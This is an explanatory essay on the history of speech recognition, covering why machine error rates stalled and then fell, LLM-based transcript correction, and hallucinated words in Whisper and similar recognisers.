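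Liberman plotted the log odds of an error against the log of the perplexity for Lee and Chen's four results, and the points lay close to a straight line. Extending the line to 26,000 equally likely words gave an error rate of 90.5% for the machine. He warned that this projection was unreliable, partly because single words are easier to recognize than connected speech.

He later added a more serious caveat about κ, the extra weight that recognisers give the language model. Lee and Chen had set it to 15 throughout, which was best for the bigram and trigram models. Lowering it to 14 for the model with only word frequencies reduced the error rate from 32.8% to 31.1%. Recognisers also have a setting that penalises inserted words, and its best value may change with the language model. Liberman concluded that the experiment was a less than ideal way to compare machines with people.

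The 69.2% figure is probably the least informative. Rogier van Dalen pointed out in a comment on the post that a recogniser with no language model may choose at random between words that sound the same, such as "do" and "due". A person hearing the words in isolation could do no better. People also know which words are common, so the fairest comparison with someone listening to scrambled words is the model that uses only word frequencies.

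By that comparison, the machine gained about as much from context as people did. Its error rate fell from 32.8% to 5.1% when it could use the two preceding words. In Boothroyd and Nittrouer's formula, that drop gives a k of about 2.7, almost exactly the value for people hearing normal sentences. The match is partly luck, since the sentences were different and the formula does not account for inserted words. Still, the match makes it harder to argue that machines of this kind failed mainly because they could not use context.

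Recognisers were much worse than people at identifying speech sounds. In reply to another comment, Liberman wrote that they typically got about 30% of individual sounds wrong on material like this. If a word has five sounds and the errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is 0.7^5, or about 17%. People misheard only about 2% of whole nonsense syllables, although those were spoken separately and clearly.

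### How much of the gap was hearing

The experiments support Pierce on how people follow conversation. If people make 4% errors in conversation and k is 2.7, the formula implies an error rate of about 30% without context, which is plausible given Pollack and Pickett's 45% for very short excerpts. But recognisers also used context, so context contributed to the gap between people and recognisers only to the extent that people used it better.

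One of Lippmann's tests comes close to separating the two causes. A machine searched conversations about credit cards for 20 keywords, such as "card" and "charge". It often mistook similar-sounding words for keywords, such as "far" for "card". Two people listened to the stretches it had picked out and judged whether each contained the keyword. Because they rejected its false alarms, the machine could accept more doubtful matches, so the system missed fewer keywords.

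The machine alone missed 31.1%. When people heard each stretch with only a tenth of a second on either side, the figure fell to 12.8%. With two seconds on either side, it fell to 7.4%, close to the experiment's best possible result of 7.2%. Hearing the word itself therefore accounted for 18.3 of the 23.7 points of improvement, or about 77%. The other 23% came partly from grammar and meaning and partly from getting used to the voice, which the longer stretches also allowed. However, the test made hearing easier, because people knew which word to listen for and keywords are usually clearer than words like "of".

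In another experiment in Lippmann's review, speakers had a conversation and then read a transcript of it aloud. A recogniser's error rate was 52.6% on the conversation and 28.8% on the reading. The words to predict were the same both times, so nearly half of the errors on the conversation came from the way people spoke. Either a better language model or a better acoustic model might have prevented some of them.

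We can also estimate how many errors better prediction would have prevented. In an informal game in which people guessed the next word of a sentence, their perplexity was a third or less of a trigram model's. A commenter on Language Log mentioned a rule of thumb that the word error rate rises with the square root of perplexity. By that rule, cutting perplexity to a third would have reduced the 43% error rate on Switchboard to about 25%. The line through Lee and Chen's results gives about 23%. By either estimate, a machine that predicted words as well as people do would still have made about six times as many errors as people did.

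On this estimate, better prediction would have closed nearly half of the 39-point gap between machines and people. In the keyword test, context accounts for less than a quarter of the gap. The two figures differ partly because better hearing and better use of context can correct the same errors, and those corrections are attributed to whichever improves first. So hearing probably accounted for between half and three-quarters of the gap in the mid-1990s.

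The balance may have changed as acoustic models improved. The best system in NIST's 2004 test had an error rate of 15.2%. By the square-root rule, predicting words as well as people do would have cut that to about 9%, closing a little over half of the remaining gap to the usual human estimate of 4%. This assumes that people still predicted words three times as well as the machine's language model, and that a rule based on other recordings applies to telephone calls. If the calculation is roughly right, neither better acoustic models nor better prediction alone would have been enough to match people.

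## What ended the stall

Acoustic models improved first. In 2011, three Microsoft researchers used a neural network to score frames of sound in an otherwise conventional recogniser. With the same language model as before, the recogniser made a third fewer errors on telephone calls. Neural language models also lowered error rates in the following years, but by a smaller proportion.

### How a neural network scores a frame

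Older acoustic models described each state of the hidden Markov model with a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell curves showing which sounds the state tends to produce. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) compare this method to describing the surface of a sphere with simple bell curves. That takes a very large number of curves, whereas the right kind of formula needs only a few numbers. Speech is similar, because a small number of movements in the mouth and throat produce the hundreds of numbers in a stretch of frames. Recognisers that used these simple curves also gained little from processing several neighbouring frames at once.

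A deep neural network can use those neighbours. Microsoft's network received 11 frames, the one it was scoring and five on either side, and passed them through seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each. Each unit computed a weighted sum of its inputs and converted it to a number between 0 and 1 for the next layer. The final layer gave a probability to each of 9,304 states, which represented parts of speech sounds in particular contexts, such as the start of a T after an S. An older recogniser had already matched the training transcripts to the frames. This gave each frame a presumed correct state, and the training program adjusted the weights to make that state more probable.

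The hidden Markov model needs the probability of the sound given the state, but the network supplies the probability of the state given the sound. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(sound | state) ∝ P(state | sound) ÷ P(state)

Suppose the network gives state A a probability of 0.6 and state B a probability of 0.3, but A makes up 6% of the training frames and B only 1%. Dividing each probability by the state's share of the frames gives 10 for A and 30 for B, so the sound fits B three times as well as A. The recogniser then combines these scores with those of the language model, as before.

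The idea was about 20 years old. According to Hinton and colleagues, the early networks had one hidden layer, and neither the computers nor the training methods of the time could handle many layers and large amounts of speech. Networks therefore mainly supplied extra information to conventional recognisers, as in SRI's system for the EARS programme.

### The 2011 experiment

Seide, Li and Yu reported in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011) that the new acoustic model lowered the error rate on the 2003 test's Fisher calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. Hinton and colleagues list the intermediate results. All but the last system in the table below learned from the same 309 hours of Switchboard speech.

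| Acoustic model | Switchboard calls, 2000 test | Fisher calls, 2003 test |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| The same, with five frames on either side | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| The same, trained on more accurately matched frames | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| The same, with about two-thirds of the weights removed | 16.1% | 18.5% |
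| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours of speech | 17.1% | 18.6% |

The simplest network did worse than the Gaussian mixtures. Adding neighbouring frames lowered its error rate on the Switchboard calls by 3.6 percentage points, and adding layers lowered it by another 5.3. The shallow and deeper networks each had about 45 million weights, so the second gain came from arranging the weights in more layers.

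The most striking comparison is in the last row, where the network, trained on 309 hours of speech, did as well as or slightly better than an older system trained on more than six times as much. The older system also adapted to each speaker, went over the recordings several times and combined the results, while the network transcribed them in a single pass without adapting. The Gaussian mixtures that the network beat by a third were also trained on 309 hours and used the same trigram language model. That model was trained partly on the transcripts of 2,000 hours of Fisher calls, so both systems had learned from much more conversational text than their 309 hours of speech contained.

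The record, however, fell by much less than a third. Cambridge's system had reached an error rate of 16.4% on the same Switchboard calls in 2002, only slightly worse than the network's 16.1%. The network's advantage was that it matched this elaborate system without the usual refinements, which researchers could then add.

The gain also depended on how good the older system was. Hinton and colleagues report that networks made 23% fewer errors on Google's voice input, even though the older system had trained on far more speech. On broadcast news, where IBM had carefully tuned its Gaussian mixtures and adapted them to each speaker, the network made only 7% fewer errors. In *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) later reported an improvement of over 40% on Switchboard and called it "arguably the largest gain obtained through a single technology".

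Pretraining, a technique that had revived interest in deep networks, turned out not to matter much. Researchers first trained each layer to model the sound without transcripts, then trained the whole network to recognise states. Without this first stage, the error rate on Switchboard rose by less than one percentage point. Hinton and colleagues concluded that most of the gain came from using neighbouring frames and from having the network predict thousands of detailed states.

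Faster computers were essential. Hinton and colleagues write that graphics processors, chips built to do many simple calculations at once, made training 10 to 100 times faster. In 2004 the SRI team expected to need 18 months to train networks on 2,000 hours of speech. By 2016 Microsoft needed one to three weeks to train much more complex networks.

### The same speech with better models

Laboratories kept testing new systems trained on the original 300 hours or so of Switchboard speech, which makes it possible to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more recordings.

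| System | Error rate on Switchboard calls, 2000 test |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, 2011 | 23.6% |
| Microsoft's deep network, 2011 | 16.1% |
| IBM, 2014 | 10.4% |
| Microsoft, one network with neural language models, 2016 | 7.7% |
| IBM, several end-to-end networks, 2021 | 5.0% |

Better methods therefore removed almost four-fifths of the errors without any more transcribed speech for the acoustic model. The last result comes from Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury's *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (2021). They adjusted some settings on this test, which makes the score slightly better than it should be, but they also checked the system on other recordings. On the Fisher calls from 2003, its error rate was 6.0%, compared with 27.4% for the Gaussian mixtures.

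More speech still helped, especially on less familiar material. Microsoft's 2016 paper compares the same network trained on 300 hours of speech and on 2,000. With the larger training set, the error rate fell from 7.7% to 6.6% on Switchboard and from 17.0% to 12.5% on CallHome. Both training sets contained very little conversation between friends or relatives, but the larger one had many more speakers.

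### Taking the record systems apart

The record systems of 2016 and 2017 combined several acoustic networks and several language models. Combining networks helps because they make different mistakes. The new language models were mostly recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence word by word and keep a running summary, so they can use words from much further back than a trigram model can. They also represent words as lists of numbers, so what they learn about "Tuesday" can help them predict "Thursday".

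Both Microsoft and IBM published results before and after adding each part. The first column below gives the error rate of one strong acoustic network with an n-gram language model.

| System and test | One acoustic network | Several combined | With stronger language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 2016, Switchboard | 8.6% | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| Microsoft 2016, CallHome | 14.8% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
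| IBM 2017, Switchboard | 7.2% | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| IBM 2017, CallHome | 12.7% | 12.1% | 10.3% |

Combining networks removed 5 to 15% of the errors, and the stronger language models removed 15 to 21% of those that remained. Model M, one of IBM's additions, was a statistical model based on classes of words. It accounted for half of the 1.2-point improvement on Switchboard, so the gains did not come only from neural language models.

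Most of the improvement since 2004 had already happened by the time a single acoustic network reached 8.6%. Xiong and colleagues also tested simpler networks, all with the same n-gram language model. A plain deep network had an error rate of 13.4% on Switchboard. Giving it a summary of each speaker's voice lowered this to 11.5%, and training it to favour the correct sentence instead of the correct state in each frame lowered it to 10.2%. A network with a better design, trained in the same way, reached 8.5%. Better acoustic modelling therefore removed more than a third of the plain network's errors without a neural language model.

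The most useful comparison is between IBM's 2004 and 2017 systems, which both had about 2,000 hours of training speech. The error rate on the 2003 test fell from 16.1% to 8.3%. According to Saon and colleagues, the 2017 system had an error rate of 10.0% when it used only an n-gram language model, so improvements other than the stronger language models account for 6.1 of the 7.8 points, or about 78%. On the 2004 test the share is 76%. Researchers had rarely used these recordings for a decade, so the results are unlikely to come from tuning the system to a familiar test.

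This calculation slightly overstates the contribution of acoustic modelling, because IBM's n-gram model had also grown. In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, replacing a model of 4 million word sequences with one of 37 million lowered the error rate on Switchboard from 9.3% to 8.8%, though some of that gain came from a wider search. Even after allowing for the larger n-gram model, most of the overall improvement came from better modelling of sound.

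Language models became more important as the acoustic models improved. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* ranks better language models first among that year's improvements. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) found in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* that neural language models removed 22 to 25% of the errors made by individual systems, while combining those systems afterwards removed only about 4%. Their final error rate on Switchboard was 5.1%.

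### Remembering the conversation

Microsoft's 2017 system also provided a direct test of Pierce's idea that listeners recognise words by working out what people are talking about. One of its language models took as input everything both speakers had said so far, who was speaking, and whether they were talking over each other. If machines lacked only knowledge of the topic, this model should have made a large difference.

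Giving the model the earlier conversation made the words easier to predict. Perplexity fell from 44.6 to 37.9 with the machine's own transcript of that conversation, and to 35.0 with the correct transcript. But the error rate fell only from 6.8% to 6.7%. By the rule of thumb that errors rise with the square root of perplexity, it should have fallen to about 6.3%.

Tüske and colleagues found something similar when they gave a language model earlier sentences as context. Its perplexity fell from 52.9 to 44.1, while the error rate over the whole test fell from 8.8% to 8.6%. Perhaps the words that become easier to predict from the topic are mostly ones that the acoustic model already recognises. The result counts against the idea that remembering the topic was the main thing machines lacked. It does not rule out a benefit from deeper knowledge, because these language models were small by later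 standards and following the words of a conversation is not the same as understanding it.

Another of Microsoft's 2016 results leaves more room for such a benefit. One system kept a list of up to 500 candidate transcripts for each stretch of speech. Its error rate on Switchboard was 6.6%, but always choosing the best transcript on the list would have lowered it to 2.7%. In many cases, the list contained a better transcript than the one the system chose. A system better at using meaning could have chosen some of these, but it could not have matched the 2.7% figure, which assumes that the correct transcript is already known.

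### One network for the whole task

End-to-end systems were less accurate at first. *Deep Speech* (2014) describes an early one that still used a separate 4-gram language model. Trained on 300 hours of Switchboard, it had an error rate of 25.9% on the full test, including CallHome. Adding about 2,000 hours of Fisher calls lowered this to 16.0%. Five months later, IBM's more conventional combination of neural networks and hidden Markov models averaged about 11% on the same test, so end-to-end training did not start the recovery.

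The early end-to-end systems needed so much speech because they had to learn things that engineers had previously built in, such as how to match sounds to words. Later systems needed less. Tüske and colleagues used networks that focused on different parts of a recording as they produced each piece of a word, and they artificially varied the recordings during training to keep the networks from memorising them. With 300 hours of speech, their combined system had an average word error rate of about 7.5% on the full test. With 2,000 hours, its error rate was 4.3% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome.

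Since an end-to-end network already contains a language model, adding another one counts the probability of the words twice. Tüske and colleagues corrected for this by dividing out an estimate of the network's internal language model:

score = P(words | sound) ÷ P_internal(words) × P_external(words)

By Bayes' rule, the first two terms together are proportional to P(sound | words), the score that the acoustic model supplied in the classic design. The correction therefore restores the classic split between acoustic and language scores, but in a very different system. In their tests it usually lowered the error rate by 0.2 or 0.3 points.

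External language models helped less as the amount of transcribed speech used for training increased. Adding two of them to a network trained on 300 hours lowered its error rate on Switchboard from 6.7% to 5.5%. The best single network trained on 2,000 hours had an error rate of 4.7% without them and 4.5% with them. This network had presumably learned more about which words go together from its own transcripts.

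### From 2,000 hours to millions

Transcribing speech is expensive, so researchers also looked for ways to train networks on recordings alone. In self-supervised learning, a program hides parts of a recording and trains a network to use the surrounding sound to identify what is missing. The network can learn regularities in speech this way, and engineers then train it on a smaller amount of transcribed speech.

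Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, released in 2020, learned from 53,000 hours of untranscribed audiobooks. With ten minutes of transcribed speech and a separate language model, it had an error rate of 4.8% on clear audiobook recordings. Reading aloud is much easier to recognise than conversation, and the language model had learned from a large amount of text. Even so, the network had learned about sound mostly from recordings without transcripts, which is closer to how a child learns.

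For its 2022 system Whisper, OpenAI collected 680,000 hours of recordings from the internet that already had a transcript or translation. About 440,000 of those hours were English speech with English transcripts, and the rest covered other languages and translation into English. Many of the transcripts were imperfect, but the recordings included a much wider range of voices, microphones and subjects than Switchboard. A 2023 version used 1 million hours of this kind and another 4 million that an earlier version of Whisper had transcribed.

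By 2025 no single design or amount of data had won. Meta's Omnilingual ASR learned from 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech and covered more than 1,600 languages. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, which led a public ranking of English recognisers when it came out that July, learned from about 234,000 hours of speech, far less than Whisper. Canary-Qwen connected a network that processes sound to a large language model, which wrote the transcript. The language model had already learned from an enormous amount of text, so the count of speech hours omits much of the system's training.

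Whisper still made mistakes, although its training data eventually reached both ranges at which Moore had projected an error rate of zero. But his projection for broadcast news reached 4% only at about 110,000 hours, while IBM reached 4.3% on Switchboard with 2,000. The comparison is rough because the recordings differ, but it suggests that better methods had made each hour of speech far more useful. Laboratories needed the larger amounts of speech mainly to handle more languages and conditions.

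### How the explanations fared

Lippmann's explanation best fits what happened. The first large gain came from analysing sounds better, as he had recommended, with the language model unchanged. He had correctly located the weakness using evidence from digits and nonsense syllables, although that evidence could not have shown engineers what to replace the weak part with.

Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan were right that a better design could exist than the one everyone was tuning. The shallow network in the 2011 experiment did worse than the Gaussian mixtures, as the three would have expected of a new approach. But the deep network won on the standard measure almost as soon as researchers tried it at full scale, so pressure to lower error rates did not prevent the change at that point. Slow computers explain the earlier delay at least as well as that pressure does. Better funding for neural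 networks in the 1990s might have brought the breakthrough sooner, but probably not by many years.

The evidence partly supports Wegmann and Gillick's diagnosis. They blamed the assumption that frames are independent, and neighbouring frames did turn out to be very useful. But the 2011 system still multiplied the scores of successive frames as if each were new evidence, so it improved without correcting the fault they had identified. Training on whole sentences cut errors further and may have compensated for some of the overconfidence this multiplication caused. End-to-end networks with a decoder later dropped the independence assumption.

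A shortage of data was not the main obstacle on Switchboard, although those who blamed it were right that more speech would help. In 2015, IBM's researchers expected that matching human accuracy would probably take several orders of magnitude more training data. Six years later, the company had cut its error rate from 8.0% to 4.3% with about the same 2,000 hours of speech. Moore's conclusion that researchers needed a method that learned more from each hour has held up better than his estimates. A 2014 chart by Huang and colleagues showed the error rate of older systems levelling off as training speech increased, while that of deep networks kept falling. They warned that its figures were imprecise because they came from many different papers.

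Baker and colleagues had hoped that studying how people listen would lead to progress. One ability they wanted machines to copy was adapting to a new speaker. This did help, but engineers achieved it with a statistical summary of the voice, without having to discover how the brain does it.

Pierce's position held up worst, because error rates on conversation between strangers fell to about 5% with language models that had nothing like the native speaker's intelligence he thought necessary. Fortner's claim that more data and computing power made no difference was also wrong, since both helped once researchers had a model that could use them.

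Pierce's supporters can still point out that better language models removed about a fifth of the errors in the record-setting systems, and that the correct words were often among the candidates those systems rejected. Fortner's complaint about unusual words also still applies when the word error rate is low, because a machine can get 95% of words right and still miss the name of the person who called. Correcting such mistakes may require understanding, but that is a separate question from whether error rates could fall without it.

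## Whether automating human error correction requires understanding language

People correct what they mishear so easily that they often do not notice doing it. Pierce thought a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence to do the same. A common version of this view is that automating the correction requires a nearly complete understanding of how people process language, which can mean three things:

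- The theory claim: engineers need a scientific account of human language processing before they can build such a machine.
- The imitation claim: the machine has to process language the way people do.
- The competence claim: the machine has to match people's command of language and knowledge of the world, by whatever method.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a machine might match people's competence by a method unlike anything in the brain, and its builders might not know how it worked.

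The claim that automating error correction requires a theory of language is the easiest to test, and the history of speech recognition contradicts it. Error rates on Switchboard fell to about 5% although nobody had worked out how the brain recognizes a word. Engineers trained networks to predict words, and better predictions led to better corrections. They did this without a good theory, though one might have helped them do it sooner.

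### Prince and prints

The other two claims depend on what a recogniser needs to choose between transcripts that sound alike. Many English speakers pronounce "prince" and "prints" almost identically, so a recogniser can't easily tell them apart by sound.

| What the speaker said | What identifies the right word | Whether a trigram model can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The prince was late | "Was" needs a singular subject | Yes, because "prince was" is far more common than "prints was" |
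| The prints from the gallery in Vienna were late | "Were" needs a plural subject | No, because five words separate the two |
| The prints will travel in a cardboard tube | A prince does not fit in a cardboard tube | No, and the model will probably choose "prince" |

Grammar is enough to identify the right version of the sentence about Vienna, but only if the model uses the previous six words as context. Both versions of the sentence about the tube are grammatical, so choosing between them requires something else. Suppose a trigram model gives "the prince will travel" 20 times the probability of "the prints will travel". The version with "prince" will stay 20 times as probable whatever comes after "travel", because the model predicts each word from only the previous two, and those are now the same in both versions.

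A model that can use the whole sentence might give "in a cardboard tube" 1,000 times more probability after "prints" than after "prince". That would outweigh the earlier preference for "prince" and put "prints" ahead by 50 to 1. The longer context lets the model use this evidence only if it has learned from its training text that prints, unlike princes, go in tubes. The transcript is the same whether one calls this a fact about the world or an association between words.

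### Rescoring and rewriting

The simplest way to use a large language model is rescoring. The recogniser produces a list of candidate transcripts, the language model scores each one, and the program outputs the candidate with the best combined score. Rescoring cannot recover a word that is missing from every candidate. In rewriting, the language model receives the list and writes its own transcript, so it can combine parts of several candidates or supply a new word.

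*HyPoradise* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an early large test of rewriting, collected more than 334,000 lists of candidate transcripts, each paired with the correct transcript. Recognisers normally throw away useful information in these lists. On audiobooks, for example, the second candidate had fewer errors than the first 14% of the time.

For the results below, Whisper produced the candidates. A small language model rescored them, and LLaMA, a model from Meta with 13 billion weights, rewrote them. The last column gives the error rate for always choosing the best candidate, which is the lowest that rescoring could reach.

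| Recordings | Whisper alone | Rescored | Rewritten | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about air travel | 8.3% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Business news | 4.5% | 4.3% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Speech in noisy places | 11.1% | 11.0% | 6.6% | 9.1% |
| Accented English | 14.8% | 16.0% | 11.0% | 11.4% |
| Switchboard | 15.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 12.6% |

Rewriting beat the best candidate on everything here except Switchboard. But LLaMA had first been trained on thousands of corrected lists from each kind of recording, so it could also learn the usual phrases and the transcribers' habits. Without that training, it did not improve the transcripts of noisy speech. Rewriting helped least with the telephone conversations that the original debate was about, and a different way of training LLaMA raised the error rate on them to 18.4%.

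One of the corrections did require knowing a fact. In a sentence about Hong Kong bankers and China's petrochemical industry, the recogniser's two leading candidates contained "xinnepec" and "xinepec". The language model GPT-3.5 changed this to "Sinopec", the name of a Chinese oil company, though none of the candidates contained that word. It could do so because its training text had covered the company and the recogniser's had not. Here a statistical model did the opposite of what Fortner had complained about, which was that statistics replace unusual words with common ones.

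### Language models that take in sound

A language model that receives only text has to infer what was said in the recording. Newer systems, such as Canary-Qwen, avoid this by giving it the audio as well. A network converts the recording into lists of numbers in the form the language model uses internally for words, and the language model writes the transcript from these.

Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Speech*, compared this design with the older method of adding up separate scores for sound and words. Both used the same 25,000 hours of training speech and the same Alibaba Qwen2 language models. On test recordings from the same collection, the older method had an error rate of 5.8% with the smallest language model and 5.7% with the largest. Feeding the sound straight into the language model gave 6.9% and 6.1%.

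They also trained a recogniser without a ready-made language model, using only speech and its transcripts, and its error rate was 5.9%. Using Qwen2, with all its training on general text, therefore lowered the error rate by no more than about 0.2 percentage points, even with the better method. This is poor support for the competence claim, at least for recordings like those used in training. On a public set of tests that included unfamiliar material, such as meetings and company earnings calls, feeding in the sound gave an average error rate of 10.3%, compared with 11.1% for adding up scores.

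### How much a language model still adds

*Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares results from the same recogniser with different language models. On difficult audiobook recordings, the error rate was 5.02% with no separate language model. Adding one trained on about 800 million words of text for this task lowered it to 3.75%. Replacing that model with a version of Qwen2, which had learned from a far wider range of text before being adapted to audiobooks, lowered the error rate only to 3.65%, so the narrower model gave more than nine-tenths of the total improvement.

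The benefit was much larger when the recogniser had to process recordings in separate windows, without access to the sound on either side of each one.

| Sound available at once | Without a language model | With one | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 40.8% | 18.1% | 56% |
| The whole recording | 5.0% | 3.9% | 22% |

In Pollack and Pickett's experiment, people who heard 0.3-second excerpts of conversation also got roughly 45% of the words wrong. The match is a coincidence, since the recordings and tasks differed, but both experiments show that context matters most when little sound is available. Predicting words with a language model did not make up for the missing sound, and the restricted recogniser still made more than three times as many errors as the unrestricted one made without a language model.

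These results also weaken the old rule of thumb that errors rise with the square root of perplexity, which implies that halving perplexity removes 29% of errors. For the language models with lower perplexities, Zeineldeen and colleagues found that halving it removed about 17% of errors on audiobooks and only about 3% on a Spanish test that included customer service calls. The Spanish recogniser had already learned from 120 million words of transcripts, so a separate language model had less to add.

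Comparisons between different recognisers are harder to interpret. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on sentences that Americans read into their phones. An older network with no separate language model had an error rate of 32.2%, compared with 4.7% for Qwen3-ASR, which includes a large language model. But the older network had learned to transcribe from audiobooks alone, and on clear audiobook recordings its error rate was 1.8%, compared with 1.6% for Qwen3-ASR.

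A prompt that describes the context can greatly reduce a speech recogniser's errors in a specialised field. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models for Multilingual Pathology Report Generation* describes a test on 125 recordings of dictated pathology reports, in which such a prompt lowered Whisper's character error rate from 34.4% to 6.6%. The prompt can help Whisper recognise and spell technical terms, which requires much less knowledge than a pathologist has.

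### Corrections that make transcripts worse

A corrector can also replace the right word with a more plausible one. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) measured this by counting the errors fixed separately from the errors introduced. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correct another recogniser's output, either with or without the recording.

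| Recordings | Error rate before correction | After correction from text alone | After correction with the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian sentences in a synthetic voice | 4.0% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Russian audiobooks | 7.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| English medical dictation | 16.1% | 16.1% | 14.5% |

On medical dictation, correcting from text alone made no overall difference, but Gemini introduced an error into 13.8% of the transcripts that had been perfect, compared with 6.9% when it had the recording. The gap was wider when Gemini corrected its own first drafts. It introduced errors into 13 to 32% of the perfect ones without the recording, depending on the material, and 1 to 3% with it.

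In one case, Gemini had correctly written "loss of hair" and then, without the recording, changed it to "loss of hearing". A doctor could plausibly dictate either, so medical knowledge could not show which one the doctor had said. In another, the recogniser had misspelled oxiconazole, an antifungal drug, as "oxyconosol". Working from text alone, Gemini changed it to OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, but with the recording it wrote the right drug. Medical knowledge sometimes helped even without the recording, as when Gemini corrected "forxa" to Forxiga, a diabetes drug.

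Both the instructions and the access to sound differed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of hearing. But the text-only instructions told Gemini to leave doubtful passages alone, which should have reduced the damage. Some of the damage was only a matter of spelling, such as whether "postoperative" is one word. Even with the recording, an OpenAI model raised the error rate by more than eight points on two of the three sets of recordings.

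Correction tends to help more when the first transcript is bad. A bad transcript has many obvious mistakes to fix, whereas most of the odd-looking words in a good one are what the person said. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025) reports large improvements where the initial error rate was high, and occasional small losses where it was low. According to *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), GPT-4 did not lower Whisper's average error rate. In one case, GPT-4 failed to recognize the name Duolingo and replaced it with an invented phrase, raising that transcript's error rate from 50% to 300%.

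### Words that nobody spoke

Strong expectations can also produce hallucinated text. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention in *Careless Whisper*, which tested Whisper on interviews from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder. Whisper invented text in its transcripts of 187 of the 13,140 ten-second segments (about 1.4%), according to Healthcare Brew (2024), a trade news site. In one example from the paper, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this and then added several sentences nobody had spoken, including one that mentioned a "terror knife" and the killing of "a number of people".

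According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the 2024 study also found that roughly 38% of the invented passages were potentially harmful or misleading, and that Whisper invented more when recordings had long pauses. People with aphasia often pause while searching for a word, so the errors most affected people whose speech was already hardest to transcribe.

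The classic formula shows how a recognizer can transcribe a pause as a sentence. If a stretch of silence fits every sentence equally badly, the sound no longer affects the choice, and the recognizer picks the sentence whose wording is most probable. Whisper does not score sound and words separately, but its decoder behaves similarly when the sound contains no speech. Its training made this worse. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) points out that nobody checked the training transcripts by hand, so some of them paired music or silence with unrelated text.

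The problem was still common two years later. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 62% of 42 silent clips, 97% of 600 music clips and 90% of 1,168 clips of other sounds without speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) had reported a rate of 40.3% for the same model. These rates depend on the sounds and the software settings, and they don't measure performance on ordinary speech, but an ideal transcriber would write no words for any of these sounds.

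Recognisers that contain large language models also write text when the recording is noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM*, a 2026 paper about recognising whispered speech, tested four of them on recordings of noise, and they wrote text for 25 to 36% of the files. The paper also describes a system that learned to judge how uncertain the sound was, which lowered the rate to 4.5%.

A more powerful language model does not necessarily invent more words. Ginjala and colleagues blanked out parts of recordings and found that systems containing large language models inserted far fewer words than Whisper, which often got stuck repeating a phrase. Whisper could also invent words when the recording was undamaged. When a speaker with an Indian accent said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", it wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". This is an extreme case of Fortner's complaint, and the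 result looks normal.

The best evidence on difficult real speech comes from *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), in which people listened to 3,611 clips of earnings calls and marked words in the transcripts that did not correspond to any sound. The seven recognisers tested invented text in 21 to 44% of the clips. These rates are not typical, because the researchers had chosen clips on which the recognisers disagreed. Much of the invented text was harmless, such as "you", "okay" or "thank you", but a language model classified more than a quarter of the inventions as seriously changing the meaning, even for the better recognisers.

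Training a recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training. It wrote words for only 17% of the silent clips, but it recovered 41% of the phrases that people had really spoken, down from 70% before that training. Zolkepli then added recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", in a synthetic voice, so that the recogniser had to learn to detect when those words were present. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. It learned this from better examples, without being given more knowledge of what the phrases mean.

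### Confident mishearing in people

People make a similar mistake. *Using Eye-Tracking to Investigate an Activation-Based Account of False Hearing* (Failes and Sommers, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which listeners heard sentences such as "The shepherd watched his sheath", with noise over the last word. The researchers warned them that some sentences would be misleading, and misleading sentences outnumbered helpful ones by three to one. Older adults still reported the expected word (here, "sheep") about 50% of the time, and younger adults 39%. Older adults were completely certain of the wrong word in 16% of cases, and younger adults in 4%.

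Van Os, Kray and Demberg (2021), in *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise*, argue that such errors are what a sensible listener should make. In their account, a listener chooses the word with the highest value of:

P(word | context) × P(sound | word)

The listener is following the classic recogniser's rule, which multiplies how well each word fits the sound by how likely the word is in context. Suppose a sentence about a shepherd watching something makes "sheep" 50 times more likely than "sheath". In a quiet room, the sound might fit "sheath" 100 times better, so the listener hears "sheath" by 2 to 1. If noise reduces that advantage to 3 times, "sheep" wins by about 17 to 1. The listener has followed the same rule both times, and it usually gives the right answer because most shepherds watch sheep.

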